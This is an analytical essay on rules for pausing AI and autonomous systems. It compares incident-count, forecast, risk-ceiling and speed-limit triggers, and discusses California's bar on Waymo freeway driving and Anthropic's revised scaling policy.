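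Growth has a similar effect. If use of the system rises by half and each task is as safe as before, the chance that the eight-incident rule triggers a pause within a year rises from 5% to 37%. Setting the threshold per million tasks avoids this. If a regulator applies the rule to 20 independent developers, each with a 5% yearly chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of them pauses because of a false alarm in a given year is 64%.

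### Counts, severe incidents and forecasts as triggers

A count of minor incidents can reveal a change in the incident rate but not in p. The table compares this count with two other triggers for a pause, for a developer with 30 incidents a year and a p of 1%. The staged test in the table is the one described earlier, with 900 faulty commands.

| Trigger | Fires within a year if nothing changes | If the incident rate doubles | If p doubles |
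|---|---|---|---|
| Eight incidents in a month | 5% | 82% | 5% |
| One severe incident | 26% | 45% | 45% |
| 15 of 900 staged faults pass every safeguard | 4% | 4% | 79% |

A single severe incident is weak evidence that the rate of such incidents has changed, because one could also have occurred at the old rate. It can still justify a pause if it exposes a fault that the developer can repair. However, a pause that begins only after a severe incident comes too late to prevent the first one.

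Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, partly avoid this by calling for immediate escalation, before anyone confirms harm, when an AI system helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when someone steals a model's weights, or when a developer loses control of a model. In such cases the developer who sees the first step may never see the damage, so by the time harm is proven it could be too late to intervene. Other near misses lead only to an alert. These rules concern international coordination, but a pause rule could make the same distinction.

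A forecast can combine all this evidence, but the prior determines which incidents trigger a pause. Suppose a regulator requires a pause when the forecast chance of a severe incident in the next year exceeds 30%. With the weak prior, the forecast for a developer with 24 quiet months is 18%, and one severe incident triggers a pause by raising it to 46%. Minor incidents don't affect this forecast. With the Beta(2, 198) prior, one severe incident among 60 gives a forecast of 28%, which is too low to trigger a pause. About 125 minor incidents with no severe one would trigger it.

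The weak prior also puts a new product's risk above 30% until the product has run for eleven and a half months without a severe incident, which it can't do while paused. A regulator would therefore have to specify in the rule a prior based on evidence from similar systems.

### Forecasts from inside the companies

The most developed proposal for a forecast trigger is economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). Abaluck suggests that an outside agency build forecasting models, called evaluators, with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently forecast the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans continued. If the forecasts passed a threshold, further development of frontier models would normally pause, and the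 agency could then carry out a long human audit.

Each forecast has to be as precise as a contract in a prediction market. Abaluck's example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, if OpenAI deploys a future model without enhanced safeguards by June 1, 2028. An incident counts only if access to the model contributed substantially to it.

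The plan's best feature is that development restarts only when the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low for a fixed period. Forecasters would have little reason to lower their estimate unless the developer had repaired something or the audit had produced reassuring results, so waiting would not be enough to end a pause.

Nobody can check forecasts of a million deaths against a record, so Abaluck adds validation events, which are more frequent outcomes such as model release dates, benchmark results for unreleased models, and security incidents short of disaster. The evaluators would have to show that inside information lets them beat public forecasts of the same events. Abaluck finds that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy. He would therefore add superforecasters'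 predictions until the models catch up.

Accurate predictions of validation events, like good results on tests at a middle severity level, need not mean that forecasts of disasters are accurate. An evaluator could predict release dates perfectly from internal schedules and still know little about the chance of a biological attack. Security incidents seem a better choice, because at least some of them could share causes with disasters. Another problem is that pausing deployment after a high forecast prevents the conditions the forecast assumed, so only low forecasts get tested.

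Abaluck does not specify a threshold, though he says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. He also recognises that a conditional forecast does not show how much a particular response would help. The pause rule depends on Δ, the reduction in risk, but the evaluators would supply only the level of risk. A high forecast is a good reason to look for a remedy, but a pause may not be the right one.

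### Risk ceilings

A risk ceiling caps the danger a company may create in a given period. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as an example, a ceiling of 1% existential risk per month for each leading company. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk, and regulators would use a weighted average of their estimates.

A risk of one percent a month is twice what would justify a $50 million pause to avoid a loss of only $10 billion. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, acknowledges that the figure is enormously high and notes that American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. It chose one percent as a limit the United States might achieve without losing its lead over China, and still expects companies to find it hard to meet.

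Gan (2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*) asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from operating a given model and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, however fast a company does so. Incident counts from deployed systems are evidence about state hazard, but they provide very little evidence about the hazard of the next step.

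The distinction matters because a pause in development leaves the current model running. Let m be the fraction by which a month of safety research lowers all later hazard, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the hazard of running the current model for a month. A short pause lowers the total if

m × A > w

In Gan's scenario, the total hazard is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's pause at the start lowers that hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. After about 16 months of the 18-month development period, a pause with the usual share of safety research raises the risk, because the current model is by then dangerous to run and little later hazard remains for new research to reduce. A pause in deployment would remove much of w, but the company might go on building stronger models in the meantime.

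The ceiling in the scenario is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, and the rival's progress allows at most a year of delay. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so that research must halve the hazard almost six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 available months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both limits.

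Gan also finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The company spends a year only on safety research, then develops at the original speed and puts its spare computing power into safety. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the main scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Nearly all the inputs, including the 75%, are the AI Futures Project's judgments or Gan's illustrative choices, so the results show how the promises depend on one another and are not forecasts.

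A ceiling also allows more total risk than it may seem to. If the risk stayed at 4.9% a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe over that period would be 77%.

### Speed limits

A regulator can limit how fast deployment grows instead of stopping it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that is either good or bad for society. People learn which it is partly by using it more and partly by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society if the technology turns out to be good, or lose less if it turns out to be bad.

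The proposed limit caps the scale of the technology, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. It sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the company privately learns. If the company keeps the scale below the cap, it has had bad news or is waiting for better information. Either reason serves society too, so the regulator needs no tax or penalty below the cap. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is also the only policy with an equally good worst case that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

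In their main model, the case for a cap comes from learning. If benefits and risks both grow in proportion to use, the simple pause rule gives the same answer for a thousand users as for a million. Starting with a thousand is still better, because the developer may discover a severe fault before it can do much harm. But a smaller release also slows learning from use. A developer that opened its system to a tenth of its users would expect three incidents a year instead of 30, so most of the evidence would have to come from tests.

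The proof assumes that nobody can reverse an expansion. That fits a model whose weights are public, since anyone may have copied them, but much less so a driverless taxi service, whose operator can stop the cars within a day.

### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. On November 5, three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone cases involved no injuries or collisions. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

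The department acted on near misses, mainly because they kept happening after attempts to prevent them. Its published reasons don't include a forecast or a numerical threshold. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo had voluntarily paused freeway rides in May because of similar cases, recalled its cars in June, and resumed the rides in July. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times between October 1 and the November recall. Three of those entries happened on November 9, three days after Waymo had tried to reduce this risk by restricting where its cars could drive.

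A count of 11 is hard to interpret without the number of closures the cars passed correctly. The entries also came in clusters, and counting the three cars on November 5 as one event and the three on November 9 as another would reduce the total to seven. The failed repairs are stronger evidence than the count, because they show that Waymo did not yet understand or control the fault.

The department also picked a more relevant precursor than the overall crash rate. Crashes per mile were falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but a lower crash rate on city streets is weak evidence about the danger to construction workers behind cones. Even if none of the 11 entries hurt anyone, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 13 chance of doing so. That is probably too high, but 11 cases are too few to rule it out.

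The condition for resuming resembles Abaluck's. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the department will then review it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The voluntary pause in May ended without a lasting repair, which is a good argument for having someone outside the company decide when to resume.

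It is harder to say whether the bar reduced total risk. Some passengers will have switched to taxis with human drivers, and others to longer robotaxi trips on city streets. Waymo's published safety comparison excludes freeways, so how these switches affected injuries is unknown.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

A company can also commit in advance to pausing. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet its own safety requirements. The policy tied the pause to model capability rather than to incidents or forecasts.

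Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that risk depends on what all developers do. It said that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument that a pause would move risk elsewhere can be correct, but it depends on how much activity would move to rivals and how much more dangerous those rivals are. The policy gives no estimate of either. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because a pause would cost it revenue even if overall risk fell.

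Anthropic kept two conditional commitments to delay in its new policy. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither commitment applies when one close competitor is careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most.

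A government can pause deployment at every company in its jurisdiction at once. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. A national pause reduces the problem of rivals continuing to deploy but doesn't remove it, because companies abroad could still do so.

### Would developers hide minor incidents?

Developers have a reason to record fewer incidents if a high count can shut down their product. Suppose the incident rate doubles to five a month and the developer records only half of them. The recorded count stays at its usual level, and the chance that the eight-incident rule triggers a pause within a year falls from 82% to 5%. The developer's engineers also lose information they need for repairs.

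Abaluck proposes auditing the records and punishing deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train or deploy models, and, in some cases, criminal charges. If hiding incidents avoids a pause that would cost $50 million and auditors catch one case in ten, the fine would have to be at least $500 million to remove the developer's expected gain from hiding them. Inspectors with direct access to the logs would raise the chance of detection and allow smaller fines, but someone would still have to check that the logs are complete.

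A pause triggered by an estimate of p would create the opposite incentive, because the developer could lower the estimate by reporting hundreds of trivial glitches. Adding 540 of them to the 60 incidents in the example would cut the estimate by about two-thirds. Neither tactic would affect a forecast with the weak prior, but that forecast would lose the early warning that was the reason for counting minor incidents.

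A regulator could also base the decision to pause on staged tests and incidents that outsiders can see, rather than on reports of minor incidents. Those reports could instead lead to help with repairs. This approach would work best for products used in public. Thousands of people saw the video of a Waymo trying to pass the highway patrol, but outsiders would not see a faulty agent inside a company's network.

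### Are the forecasts too imprecise?

A forecast does not have to be precise to support a decision. For the developer with 60 incidents, the middle 90% of the posterior for the severe rate runs from about 0.8% to 6% a month. If a severe incident would cause a $10 billion loss, a pause is justified at 0.5% a month, and the whole range is above that. If the loss would be $1.7 billion, the break-even rate is 2.9%, near the middle of the range, so the forecast is almost no help in deciding.

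That range assumes that the model and its prior are right. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty goes deeper, because nobody has imagined some disasters and so nobody can assign them a probability. It proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The method could help with severe incidents from separate causes. But the underwriters would still rely on judgment, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies would press risk assessors to call their systems safe.

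A developer can allow for imprecise forecasts by making the first response cheap. Six incidents in a month could trigger a $1 million review, and deployment would pause only if the review found a fault common to the incidents that made severe harm plausible. The developer would keep the more sensitive threshold, and false alarms would cost about $500,000 a year instead of $25 million, provided that the reviewers could recognise them. This works for faults that develop over weeks, but not for a disaster that follows its first warning within hours.

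### Would capability thresholds act earlier?

A capability threshold can stop a model before release, when there are no incidents to count. Counts of minor incidents would miss an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, so a capability threshold is probably the better trigger for a pause in that case.

In practice the thresholds have been hard to apply. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it said that models had clearly approached some thresholds but that its tests could not show whether they had passed them. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

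Abaluck objects that a threshold based on demonstrated capabilities may trigger a pause only after a dangerous change that the tests did not measure. He proposes that evaluators forecast the capability before it appears. The pause could then come earlier, but it would again depend on forecasts. A company can take precautions at its own expense while it is uncertain, as Anthropic did, but a regulator that wants to pause several companies needs a rule that is harder for them to dispute.

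### Could inflated fears block useful systems?

Exaggerated forecasts would stop systems that do more good than harm. If forecasters overstated every risk threefold, the half-percent trigger would fire at a true risk of 0.17% a month. The pause would save $17 million and cost $50 million, a net loss of $33 million. Understating every risk threefold would let the system run at a true risk of almost 1.5%, where a pause would have saved a net $100 million. Understating risk is the costlier error because a pause costs at most $50 million a month, while the expected loss from running the system keeps growing with the risk.

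This argument fails if the $50 million leaves out harm that the system prevents. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had, and in the spring of 2026 they drove about 17 million miles a month. Suspending the whole service for a month would therefore have led to about 53 more injury crashes if people had driven those miles instead. California avoided that harm by stopping only the driving in which the dangerous failures had occurred and letting the cars continue to drive on city streets.
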